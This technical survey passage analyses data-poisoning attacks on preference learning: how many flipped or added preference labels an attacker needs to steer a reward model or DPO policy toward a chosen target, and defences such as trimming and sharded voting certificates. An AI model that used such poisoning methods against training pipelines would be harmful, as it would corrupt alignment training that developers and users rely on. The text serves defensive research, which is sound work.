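Kusaka and colleagues write the trained reward model as $r(x,y)=\mathbf r^\top\phi_\omega(x,y)$, where $\omega$ stands for all the weights below the linear layer. Many settings of these weights give identical scores. For example, doubling every feature and halving the linear weights leaves every score unchanged, so this kind of ambiguity is harmless. Ambiguity matters when two reward models fit the labels equally well but score some responses differently.

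Reward models that fit the preference data equally well can differ on responses outside the dataset. Suppose that in every preference pair the longer response is also the more confident one. The network can fit the labels equally well by learning a feature for length or a feature for confidence, but the two reward models will score a short, confident answer differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls reward inference from comparisons "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". With frozen features, having many more pairs than features usually rules out this ambiguity. A network with billions of trainable weights has far more weights than any preference dataset has pairs, so that argument doesn't apply.

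Best-fitting reward models can also differ on the dataset itself. The loss is strictly convex in the reward differences, but the set of reward differences that a network can produce need not be convex. For example, a very small network might have room for only one feature, and two different features might each give the same lowest loss it can reach. Averaging the two rewards would give a lower loss, but the network can't represent the average.

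Kusaka and colleagues note that when the reward model's features are also trained, the outcome may depend on the initial weights and the training algorithm. The same flipped labels could therefore succeed against one defender and fail against another who minimises the same loss equally well.

### A weaker definition of success

To give the attack a definite cost, Kusaka and colleagues relax the definition of success so that the target reward only has to be one of the minimisers, whether or not training finds it. This definition is meant to serve the defender. If a given number of flips can't make the target a minimiser, no defender who reaches a minimum will learn the target reward.

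They also let the attacker choose among feature maps. Several settings of $\omega$ may be able to represent the target reward, and the attacker picks the one, $\bar\omega$, that makes the attack cheapest. The condition on the label changes $\zeta$ becomes

$$\Phi_{\bar\omega}\zeta=\Phi_{\bar\omega}(\theta_A-\theta_O),$$

with the same box constraints as before. The features in which the attacker first specified the target, $\omega_A$, are one of the options. The minimum cost is therefore at most the frozen-feature cost calculated with $\Phi_{\omega_A}$, which is Proposition 5. Kusaka and colleagues conclude that attacks on trained features are no harder than attacks on frozen ones, provided that the attacker knows the target's features.

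But the equation covers only the linear layer. It ensures that no other weights on the features $\bar\omega$ fit the labels better than the target does, while the defender's network can change the features too. If the target is a minimiser over the whole network, it must fit the labels at least as well as the alternatives on every feature map that can represent it. The labels must then satisfy the equation for all those maps at once, so the attacker can't choose the most convenient one. Against a defender who minimises over the whole network, the frozen-feature cost with $\Phi_{\omega_A}$ is therefore a lower bound on the attack cost, although it appears in Proposition 5 as an upper bound on the relaxed problem.

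In the six-pair example, suppose the network can use either the original feature alone or both that feature and a second one, whose value differs between the two responses only in the fourth pair. The target has a weight of −0.377 on the first feature and 0 on the second. If the attacker may choose the one-feature map, flipping the fourth label is enough, for an attack cost of 1. But the target then has a loss of 3.89, and the network can get arbitrarily close to 3.47 by reducing the first weight to zero and using the second feature to push the fourth pair's reward difference far below zero. Unlike the target, the resulting model scores both responses equally in each of the other five pairs. To make the target a true minimiser, the attacker has to satisfy the two-feature equation, which raises the attack cost to about 1.49.

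### One condition instead of thousands

Theorem 6 takes the attacker's freedom to its limit. Suppose the network could arrange its features so that, on the dataset, they carried no information except the target reward. The $n$ equations would then collapse into one. With $d^A_i$ for the target's reward difference on pair $i$, it is

$$\sum_i d^A_i\,\zeta_i=\sum_i d^A_i\,(\theta_{A,i}-\theta_{O,i}).$$

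The theorem states that the minimum cost under this single condition is a lower bound on the cost of the relaxed problem, and equals it if such features exist. The last line of the printed proof reverses the inequality, but the earlier steps support the theorem as stated. Any label change that satisfies the $n$ equations also satisfies the single condition, so the minimum cost under that condition can't be higher.

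If the target reward is multiplied by a number $s$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ at $s=1$ is $\sum_i d^A_i\big(\sigma(d^A_i)-\theta_i\big)$. The condition sets this derivative to zero. The labels therefore only have to make the target fit better than rescaled copies of itself, not better than every other reward function.

A rough calculation shows how much this reduces the label changes an attacker needs. Suppose the target's reward differences follow a standard normal distribution and the clean 0/1 labels are unrelated to it. The attacker can meet the single condition with the smallest total change by flipping the labels that contradict the target where the reward differences are largest. This takes about 12.6 per cent of all labels, or 20,000 in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. At the other extreme, a network may be flexible enough to adjust the reward difference on every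 pair separately. The target is then a minimiser only if every label probability equals the target's prediction. The attacker has to change each label by one half on average, which is equivalent to about 80,000 flips in total.

Kusaka and colleagues warn that treating Theorem 6 as the real cost may be too conservative, because training may settle on a different minimiser, it may not reach a minimum at all, and the collapsed features may not exist. The first and third possibilities make an attack harder than the theorem suggests. Incomplete training can also make it easier. The single condition sets a derivative to zero, so it constrains only a defender who reaches an exact minimum.

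The earlier one-feature attack weakens the clean weight from 0.377 to 0.2, at a minimum cost of 0.222. Gradient descent on the clean labels, starting from zero, passes through 0.2 on its way to 0.377. A defender who stops training at 0.2 has the attacker's target reward even though nobody has flipped a label. Theorem 6 covers the worst case over the features the network might learn, but it does not account for when training might stop.

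### Flips whose effect changes during training

With frozen features, full-batch training gives the same reward model for two equivalent sets of labels even if it stops early. Once the features move, this is no longer true. In their study of attacks, Yang and colleagues derive the effect of a flip for any differentiable reward model. If $w$ denotes all the trainable weights and $d_i(w)$ the reward difference on pair $i$, reversing the label changes the gradient of the loss by

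$$\pm\nabla_w d_i(w),$$

with the sign set by the original label. For a linear model on frozen features, $\nabla_w d_i$ is the feature difference, which never changes. For a trained network it depends on the current weights. DPO has the same structure, with gradients of the policy's log-probabilities in place of gradients of the reward.

In the six-pair example, flipping the fourth label had the same effect as flipping the first three because the fourth pair had a feature difference of 3. If training shrinks that difference to 2, the three flips still shift the label-weighted sum by 3, but the single flip shifts it by only 2. Refitting the linear weight then gives −0.76 after the three flips and −0.34 after the single flip.

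The labels also affect how the features change, so two attacks that are equivalent on frozen features can produce different reward models when the features are trained. Suppose the fourth pair's difference is trainable and starts at 3, the linear weight starts at zero, and the learning rate is 0.05. Flipping the first three labels and flipping only the fourth still produce the same first step, since the features receive no gradient while the linear weight is zero. On the second step, the fourth difference falls to 2.998 after the three flips and rises to 3.002 after the single flip, and the gap then widens. After the three flips, the network eventually reverses the sign of the fourth difference and ranks all six pairs as labelled. After the single flip, the fourth difference grows without limit while the linear weight shrinks toward zero.

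Two sets of labels produce the same gradient only if they satisfy one equation for each trainable weight. With frozen features there are only a few thousand equations, so many different sets of labels for a dataset of 160,800 pairs can satisfy them. With billions of trainable weights, generally no alternative set of labels can. When Kusaka and colleagues attack language models that a defender fine-tunes in full, they calculate their lower-cost labels from the initial features, which ensures only that the linear layer starts with the same gradient as under the original attack.

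An attacker could instead use the flip effects at the target. Yang and colleagues show that if these effects cancel the clean gradient there, the target becomes a stationary point of the corrupted loss. This result is much weaker than the one for a linear model because the loss is usually not convex. A better minimum may exist elsewhere, and a small leftover gradient no longer guarantees that training ends close to the target.

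The frozen-feature calculation could be a good approximation if the features barely move. Take two attacks that are equivalent at the start and disagree on 13,000 pairs, and suppose each feature difference drifts by 0.01 in some direction. If the drifts are unrelated to the labels, they mostly cancel, and the mismatch between the two attacks has a standard deviation of about one flip. If they follow the labels, as in the example above, they can add up to a mismatch of 130 flips. Kusaka and colleagues propose an analysis with bounded feature changes as future work. This example suggests that such an analysis would need to limit the direction of the changes as well as their size.

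Yang and colleagues' paper on defences gives some indication of how much flip effects change in a small nonlinear model. They used DPO to train a policy on 6,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with a network of 272 trainable weights on top of frozen text embeddings. The attacker flipped 1,800 labels, and the defender ranked all pairs by the size of their flip effects. At the start of training, the 1,800 highest-ranked pairs included 40.9 per cent of the attacked ones, compared with the 30 per cent expected from a random choice. The defender recalculated the ranking every 500 steps, and by the last recalculation the share had risen to between 41.5 and 45.8 per cent, depending on the defence.

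Recalculating also brought the defended policy 1 to 8 per cent closer in KL divergence to the policy trained on clean labels. The initial ranking was therefore out of date by the end of training, but not badly. Full fine-tuning could change the effects of flips much more, because it also changes the embeddings, which this experiment kept frozen.

### How far reward models trained on the same preferences differ

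Retraining on the same labels with a different random seed can produce a different reward model, so the labels alone do not determine it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which responses to compare, tested this with five seeds. Overall scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark varied by only about 0.011, but scores in one category varied by 0.072. The paper attributes this to initialisation, which strongly affected the model's ability to resolve subtle preference differences. An average over many test questions can therefore hide considerable variation on the kind of response an attacker cares about.

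Reward models can also disagree when the loss has only one minimiser, if training stops before reaching it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same preferences. The median variance of the ten scores for a response was more than 3 on each of four benchmark datasets. The differences in score between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the models were not just shifted copies of one another. But all ten shared one partly trained Gemma-2B network, which the researchers froze before training a separate linear layer for each model for half an epoch. With about 50,000 pairs and 2,048 features, the best linear layer is probably unique, in which case ten exact minimisers would have agreed. The disagreement is therefore better evidence that training stopped early than that trained features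 are ambiguous.

The evidence is stronger for the base model, the language model from which developers build the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

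To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices inside the network, so the features changed during training. They compared how the models ranked words about individual achievement with words about relationships. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, but it remained when the rankings stabilised about a third of the way through.

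More data reduced the difference between the Gemma and Llama models, but in these experiments it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The same amount did not close the gap between either of them and a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, though their training included a penalty meant to preserve the network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

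These results show that preference labels don't determine some rewards, which depend largely on the base model. They don't show that one network can have two minimisers of the same loss, because Gemma and Llama differ in size and architecture. Christian and colleagues found the same leaning toward achievement or relationships in the language models' word probabilities before any reward training. *RewardBench 2* reports a related effect, in which reward models give slightly higher scores to responses that their own base model generated, whichever training data their developers used.

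With the same dataset and labels, an attacker who wanted the reward model to rank "Freedom" above "Love" might need to flip no labels if the defender starts from Llama, but many if the defender starts from Gemma. An estimate of the number of flips based only on the labels and the target would not reflect this difference.

### Richer features and cyclic preferences

Training the features also changes what a perfect fit to honest labels would recover. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study this for annotators whose tastes differ. Let $\bar p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that the features $\phi$ can't tell apart from this one. The amount by which a reward model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value splits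 exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss is the information that the features discard. The agreement cost arises because there may be no single set of scores that fits the preferences the features preserve.

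They illustrate the two parts with three responses whose preferences form a cycle. Annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, every $\tilde p_\phi$ is one half. Equal scores then fit perfectly, and the whole excess of about 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss disappears, but $\tilde p_\phi$ now contains the cycle. Equal scores are still the best fit, and the same 0.057 is now agreement cost.

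For features of dimension $d$, and reward differences no larger than the visible preferences imply, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*\;\ge\;2e_d+\frac{\ell_\delta^2}{2}\,\bar P^{\,\delta}_d,\qquad \ell_\delta=\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

Here $e_d$ is the mean squared gap between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$, and $\bar P^{\,\delta}_d$ is a weighted frequency of cycles in which every preference differs from one half by at least $\delta$. If each added dimension preserves the distinctions already made, $e_d$ can't increase, and a lower bound on the frequency of cycles can't decrease. In experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

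That last result probably reflects the fitting more than the features. If richer features preserve every distinction the coarser ones made, a flexible enough scoring function can reproduce any reward that was possible before, so the exact minimum of the total can't rise. An increase must come from something else, such as incomplete fitting, errors in estimating the loss or the limit on reward differences. By this measure, richer features would not harm a defender who achieved optimal recovery, but that defender would still face the cycles.

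Dong and colleagues also argue that training features and reward together is not guaranteed to find the best balance. In their model, each round refits both and then shifts the responses toward those with high rewards. Neither part of the loss has to fall between rounds, and the process settles only when the reward is constant on the data. Their argument concerns repeated rounds of data collection, so it does not show that a single fine-tuning run on a fixed dataset would fail.

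Cycles of comparisons also matter for attack cost. Equal label changes around a cycle cancel in the original Bradley–Terry model, and they still cancel when the features are trained, because the reward differences around a cycle sum to zero whatever network computes the scores. They also cancel in mini-batch training if the defender processes all the comparisons for a prompt together, as InstructGPT's developers did, because each step then has the same gradient with or without the changes.

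The number of such changes depends on how many responses to each prompt the annotators compare. Nine responses form 36 pairs but have only eight independent reward differences, so the label probabilities can change in 28 independent directions without affecting any reward model. An attacker can make these changes only by labeling the pairs separately, not by submitting a single ranking, because any two different rankings give at least one response a different number of wins. No such change is possible in a dataset with one comparison per prompt.

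## Cost bounds that ask less of the learner

Kusaka and colleagues' cost bounds apply to an attacker who must hit the target exactly and a defender who finds the exact minimum of the loss. Other theorists have relaxed one or both conditions. Nika and colleagues keep the exact minimum but let the trained policy miss the target slightly, as do Yang and colleagues in their study of attacks. In their paper on defences, Yang and colleagues bound the damage after any number of training steps. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, assume almost nothing about how training works. The guarantees with weaker assumptions give less information about the cost of reaching one particular reward.

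| Analysis | Attacker | What training must do | What the analysis bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues | Adds pairs | Reach the exact minimum of a penalised loss | Pairs needed to bring the policy close to a target |
| Yang and colleagues, on attacks | Flips labels | Reach the exact minimum of a penalised DPO loss | Flips needed to come close to a target |
| Yang and colleagues, on defences | Flips up to $K$ labels | Follow full-batch gradient descent within a bounded region | Distance from clean training after any number of steps |
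| Ghitu and Wicker | Changes up to $k$ examples | Return the same model whenever the data are the same | Whether the output of a group of models can change |

### Adding pairs to a clean dataset

Nika and colleagues study an attack in which the attacker adds $m$ pairs to $N$ clean ones. The defender's loss includes a quadratic penalty of weight $\lambda$. The attack succeeds if the resulting policy's probabilities are close enough to those of the target policy.

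One added pair has only a limited effect. Let $\mathbf r_A$ be the weights of the target reward, and let $x$ be the margin by which the target reward favours the response that the added pair labels as preferred. The pair helps to cancel the clean data's pull away from the target. Its contribution, measured along $\mathbf r_A$, is

$$\frac{x}{1+e^{x}}\le 0.278,$$

with the maximum at a margin of about 1.28. A pair with a smaller margin has too small a feature difference to matter much. If the margin is larger, the target reward already predicts the label so confidently that training hardly reacts to the pair.

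If $\mathbf g$ is the gradient of the penalised clean loss at the target, the attacker needs at least $\mathbf r_A^\top\mathbf g/0.278$ added pairs to make the target the exact minimiser. When $\mathbf r_A^\top\mathbf g$ is positive, that number, rounded up, is enough if the attacker can find feature differences of any length. Nika and colleagues describe added pairs that point along $\mathbf r_A$, but these cancel the clean gradient only if it is parallel to $\mathbf r_A$. The attacker can reach the minimum number with pairs that point along $\mathbf g$ instead.

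Features have length at most 1 in this analysis, so each clean pair adds at most 2 to the length of $\mathbf g$. This leads to an upper bound for RLHF with a KL penalty:

$$m\;\le\;\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\mathbf r_A\|^2+2N\|\mathbf r_A\|}{0.278}\right\rceil .$$

For RLHF without a KL penalty, their upper bound contains the factor $2N+\lambda$, so it also grows with the clean dataset.

An attack can require many more added pairs than flipped labels. Suppose a feature differs by 1 in all 160,800 pairs, annotators are evenly split, and the attacker wants to raise the feature's weight from 0 to 1. This takes 37,154 flipped labels or about 133,000 added pairs. Flipping a label changes the gradient by the full feature difference, while adding a pair changes it by that difference multiplied by the probability the target assigns to the opposite label. That probability is small when the target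 strongly favors the pair's label. The upper bound for the same attack is 1.15 million pairs, nearly nine times the number the attacker needs.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues work with the parameters of a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalising term. Let $\mathbf w_A$ be the target's parameters, $\mathbf w_{\mathrm{ref}}$ those of the reference model and $\mathbf w_O$ those that the clean data would produce. When the tolerance is negligible, their upper bound is

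$$m\;\le\;2\left\lceil\frac{(\tau N+\lambda)\,\|\mathbf w_O-\mathbf w_A\|\,\big(3\|\mathbf w_A\|+\|\mathbf w_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\big)}{2\times0.278}\right\rceil .$$

They also prove a lower bound. If $\epsilon'$ is a large enough tolerance on the squared distance between parameters, the attacker needs

$$m\;\ge\;2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\big(\|\mathbf w_A-\mathbf w_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2}{2\times0.278}\right\rceil-N .$$

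The first term is the number of pairs any dataset would need to keep the policy near the target despite the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The bound then subtracts $N$, as if every clean pair already helped the attacker.

### Does the cost grow with the dataset?

In these theorems, the number of added pairs grows linearly with the original dataset only in the upper bounds, which give a number that is enough for the attack. The theorems do not establish that the attacker must add linearly many pairs, which is how Yang and colleagues summarise this work in their study of attacks. In the DPO lower bound, $N$ has a minus sign, so for a fixed penalty the bound falls as the clean dataset grows. With $\lambda=1$, a distance of 20 between target and reference, and a tolerance of zero, the bound is vacuous for any dataset with more than about 1,400 pairs. Nika and colleagues acknowledge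 that the bound can become vacuous, and argue that real targets tend to lie far from the reference model.

For a fixed target, the number of pairs an attacker must add should still grow linearly with $N$, but for a simpler reason. Each added pair changes the gradient of the DPO loss by less than $2\tau$, because a feature difference has length at most 2. To make the target the exact minimiser, the attacker must cancel the clean gradient $\mathbf g$ at the target, which takes at least $\|\mathbf g\|/2\tau$ pairs. If developers collect more comparisons of the same kind, that gradient grows roughly in proportion to $N$. The rate of growth depends on how badly the target fits the clean labels, and it is close to zero for a target that fits them almost as well as the clean policy does.

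Nika and colleagues' lower bound can also grow with the dataset if the penalty does. They sum the loss over all pairs, but many developers average it, and a fixed penalty on the average is equivalent to a $\lambda$ proportional to $N$. In their defence experiments, Yang and colleagues use a penalty of 0.001 on an average over 160,000 pairs, which corresponds to $\lambda=160$. Their target is at a distance of about 20 from the reference model. With no tolerance, the lower bound for reaching that target would be about 73,000 added pairs. The upper bound would be more than 600 million, so a defender could learn little from the two bounds about how many pairs an attacker would actually need.

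Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model. Part of this difference comes from the penalty. The reward implied by a DPO policy has weights $\tau(\mathbf w-\mathbf w_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so a penalty of $\lambda$ on the policy's parameters is equivalent to a penalty of $\lambda/\tau^2$ on the reward's weights. With $\tau=0.1$, the same features and no clean data, the attacker needs 100 times as many pairs against DPO, however far the target is from the reference model. A defender using RLHF could get the same protection by making the reward model's penalty 100 times as strong.

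### How tolerance lowers the number of flips

Yang and colleagues build their bound for log-linear DPO on the fixed shift that each flip causes in the gradient. For pair $i$, this shift is

$$o_i\,\tau\,\Delta\psi_i ,$$

where $\Delta\psi_i$ is the policy's feature difference, $o_i$ is 1 if the clean label prefers the first response and −1 otherwise, and $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. In an exact attack, the shifts add up to $-g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the penalised clean loss at the target.

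They count an attack as approximately successful if it leaves a gradient of length at most $\varepsilon$ at the target. The flips must then produce a total shift of at least $\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon$, and no flip contributes more than $2\tau$. The number of flips is therefore at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon}{2\tau}.$$

Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\tau$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ takes more flips. However, $\tau$ also multiplies the clean pairs' share of $g^\dagger$. With no quadratic penalty and a fixed target reward, $\tau$ cancels and the bound does not depend on it.

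As with a penalised reward model, a leftover gradient of $\varepsilon$ moves the trained parameters by at most $\varepsilon/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The policy's probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the target's if its parameters are within $\epsilon/(2\sqrt n)$ of the target's, where $n$ is the number of features. With 384 features and a tolerance of 0.1 on the probabilities, that distance is about 0.0026. This condition is stricter than necessary, and many attacks that fail it would still produce a policy within the tolerance.

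A defender who wants a lower bound on flips has to use the largest curvature in the conversion instead of the smallest. In the example with 160,800 evenly split pairs, suppose that any weight of at least 0.9 counts as success. The attack then takes 33,921 flips instead of 37,154, a reduction of 3,233. Using the smallest curvature between 0.9 and 1 gives an estimated reduction of 3,162 and a minimum of 33,993, which is more flips than the attacker needs. Using the largest curvature in that range gives an estimated reduction of 3,304 and a safe minimum of 33,850.

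With many features, the two curvatures can differ greatly. A feature that differs by 1 in only 100 pairs has a curvature of at most 25, compared with about 40,200 for one that differs by 1 in every pair of the example. A leftover gradient of 25 would typically shift the rare feature's weight by 1 or more but the common feature's by only 0.0006. With the same $\varepsilon$, the learner can therefore succeed almost perfectly in one direction and fail in another.

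In the defence experiments of Yang and colleagues, cancelling most of the gradient still left the trained parameters well short of the target. Flipping 48,000 of 160,000 labels cancelled all but 9.4 per cent of $g^\dagger$. The target's parameters were 40.3 from the clean policy's, but DPO trained on the flipped labels ended only 30.7 from the clean policy, so it was still at least 9.6 from the target, almost a quarter of the original distance. Low curvature probably explains part of this gap, and incomplete convergence may explain the rest.

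### Whether any set of flips is enough

Deciding whether a successful attack exists remains NP-hard in general when the attacker has a tolerance, so Yang and colleagues assume that one exists and bound its size. The bound may therefore be 500 flips for a dataset on which no number of flips would work. In their experiments, they ensure that a successful attack exists by choosing a set of flips in advance and deriving the target from it. They search for the flips with two algorithms, one based on lattice reduction and one greedy.

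A large enough tolerance removes much of this difficulty. If fractional flips can reach the target exactly, they can do so with at most $n$ fractional labels. An averaging argument then shows that some rounding of those labels leaves a gradient of at most $\tau\sqrt n$, or $64\tau$ for 4,096 features. For any tolerance above that, an attack with whole labels exists whenever one with fractional labels does, and linear programming can determine whether a fractional one exists. The hardness result matters most for a defender worried about very precise attacks or about datasets with few pairs.

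Yang and colleagues also give conditions that rule out every attack with $K$ flips. Put the vectors $o_i\tau\Delta\psi_i$ into the columns of a matrix $V$, and let $\|V\|$ be the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch a vector. A choice of $K$ flips is a vector of zeros and ones with length $\sqrt K$, so it can shift the gradient by at most $\sqrt K\,\|V\|$. If

$$\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon>\sqrt K\,\|V\| ,$$

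then no attack with $K$ flips can succeed.

This condition can be much stronger than the earlier bound because it accounts for flips whose effects point in different directions. Suppose that 160,800 pairs have feature differences of equal length spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and that $g^\dagger$ is 500 times as long as the effect of one flip. With no tolerance, the earlier bound requires at least 500 flips, while the new condition requires at least about 6,400. Real feature differences are less evenly spread, which increases $\|V\|$ and weakens the new condition.

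Another condition uses coherence, the largest absolute cosine between the effects of any two flips. If $B$ is the largest effect of a single flip and $c$ is the coherence, no attack with $K$ flips can succeed when

$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2>B^2\big(K+cK(K-1)\big).$$

If two pairs have parallel feature differences, then $c=1$ and the right-hand side is $B^2K^2$. The condition then gives no improvement over dividing the required shift by the largest effect of one flip. Large preference datasets often contain near-duplicates, so this condition is likely to help less than the one based on $\|V\|$.

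### Guarantees at every training step

The paper on defences by Yang and colleagues drops the assumption that training reaches a minimum. It compares two runs of full-batch gradient descent with the same starting point and learning rate $\eta$, one training ordinary DPO on the clean labels and the other training a defended version after the attacker has flipped up to $K$ of the labels. The paper bounds the distance between the two runs after any number of steps $T$.

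Their main defence, Trim-K, discards the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where the score $s_i=\tau\|\Delta\psi_i\|$ measures how much a flip changes the gradient. A milder version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues split the resulting error in the gradient into a clean defence bias, which comes from discarding clean pairs, and a surviving attack bias, which comes from flipped pairs that remain. If $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the scores in descending order, the gradient of the average loss differs from the clean gradient by at most

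$$\Delta=\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{defence bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}} .$$

Each training step can widen the gap between the two runs by at most $\eta\Delta$. If the trimmed loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$, the step also shrinks the existing gap by a factor of $1-\eta\mu$. After $T$ steps, the distance between the parameters is therefore at most

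$$\frac{\Delta}{\mu}\Big(1-(1-\eta\mu)^T\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{\mu}.$$

The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of this distance. The defender can stop at any step without losing the guarantee.

The argument needs $\mu$ to be positive, but the logistic loss flattens as reward differences grow, so Yang and colleagues assume that both runs stay within a radius $R$ of the reference model. They show that a condition like this is necessary using a completely flat loss, where a constant gradient error pushes the runs apart by the same amount at every step, without limit. Trim-K does not enforce this condition. When the labels are separable, the weights grow without limit, so the assumption effectively limits training time.

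For long runs the guarantee can be very weak. For example, if every score is 1, the policy has 384 features and the defender trims 30 per cent of the pairs, then $\Delta$ is about 1.03. If the feature differences span all 384 dimensions, the curvature is at most $1/(4\times384)$, or 0.00065, so the long-run limit is at least 1,580. But two runs that stay within $R$ of the reference model can't be more than $2R$ apart, so this limit adds information only if $R$ is above 790. In the same example, the bound after ten steps with a learning rate of 0.25 is only about 2.6.

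The formula for $\Delta$ also doesn't show that trimming helps. Without a defence, $K$ flips change the gradient of the average loss by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$. That sum is one of the terms in $\Delta$, so the formula never gives a lower value for trimming than for ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues say their theorem does not rank the methods. Trimming can still help if its true defence bias is much smaller than the formula allows, which happens when the deleted pairs would have pulled the clean policy in roughly the same direction as the rest.

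### When trimming works

To test the defences, Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using 384 frozen text features. They trained on mini-batches for 100,000 steps, so the full-batch theorem does not strictly cover the experiment. In each attack, they flipped 48,000 labels (30 per cent), which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows the KL divergence from the clean policy over sets of 100 candidate responses to held-out prompts.

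| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Quadratic penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random label noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did best against the attack on the highest-scoring pairs, because it deleted exactly the pairs the attacker flipped. The remaining divergence of 0.018 is entirely defence bias, since trimming the same pairs from clean data gave the same figure.

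Against the targeted attack, trimming alone made the policy worse. It removed the 48,000 pairs with the highest scores, but these included only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs. The share of flipped labels fell from 30 to about 25 per cent, but trimming also removed nearly 28,000 clean pairs that would have strongly influenced the policy. Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from the penalty, and adding Trim-K to it reduced the divergence by a further 9.3 per cent.

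The score was still informative in this attack. When Yang and colleagues kept the penalty but deleted the same number of pairs at random from those with non-zero scores, the divergence was about 0.009 higher than with deletion by score. On clean data and under random flips, random deletion did slightly better. About 22 per cent of the pairs had a score of exactly zero, so flipping their labels would have changed nothing.

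The method that corrects for random noise assumes that every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. It gave the best result when that was true, but under the targeted attack it ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did. A defender who tested robustness only with random flips would have chosen the method in the table that performed worst under the targeted attack.

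A drawback of the penalty is that it produced a divergence of 0.069 even on clean labels. In smaller experiments with 6,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Yang and colleagues varied the size of the targeted attack. They measured divergence over only two responses per prompt, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | Trim-K with the penalty | Share of $g^\dagger$ left uncancelled |
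|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 52% |
| 20% | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.066 | 27% |
| 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.071 | 17% |

The penalised defence helped only in the attacks that flipped 20 per cent of the labels or more. Against an annotator who supplied only 2.5 per cent of the labels, the defence would probably do more harm than the attack. The last column also gives a rough idea of the attack cost. Yang and colleagues chose a demanding target, the clean policy reflected across the reference model, and flipping even 30 per cent of the labels did not fully cancel the gradient there.

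The defender also has to guess $K$. In another test, the attacker always flipped 20 per cent of the labels, and Yang and colleagues chose $K$ by comparing the defended policy with the clean one on held-out prompts. Only 15 of the 36 values they chose reached the guarantee's minimum of 20 per cent. The value of $K$ that works best in practice is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels the attacker has flipped. A real defender couldn't choose $K$ this way, because the comparison requires a policy trained on clean labels.

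### Certificates that do not depend on how training works

Ghitu and Wicker avoid analysing training. They split the preference data into disjoint shards and train one model on each. The models then generate a response by voting on each token. In the worst case, changing one example gives the attacker complete control over the vote of the model trained on that example's shard. If the leading token has at least $2k+1$ more votes than the runner-up, an attacker who changes $k$ examples can't change which token is chosen.

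This argument holds whether training converges or stops early, and whether the features are frozen or trained. It requires only that a shard with unchanged data yields the same model, which a defender can ensure by fixing the random seeds. If the defender assigns pairs to shards without looking at their labels, a label flip affects only one shard.

Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on preference training by applying DPO to 20 shards of HH-RLHF. The table covers a version of the vote with a run-off. It shows the share of test prompts for which no attack of the given size can change the first token, and the average number of opening tokens that no such attack can change.

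| Base model | First token safe, 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes | Safe opening tokens, 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 100% | 96% | 62% | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
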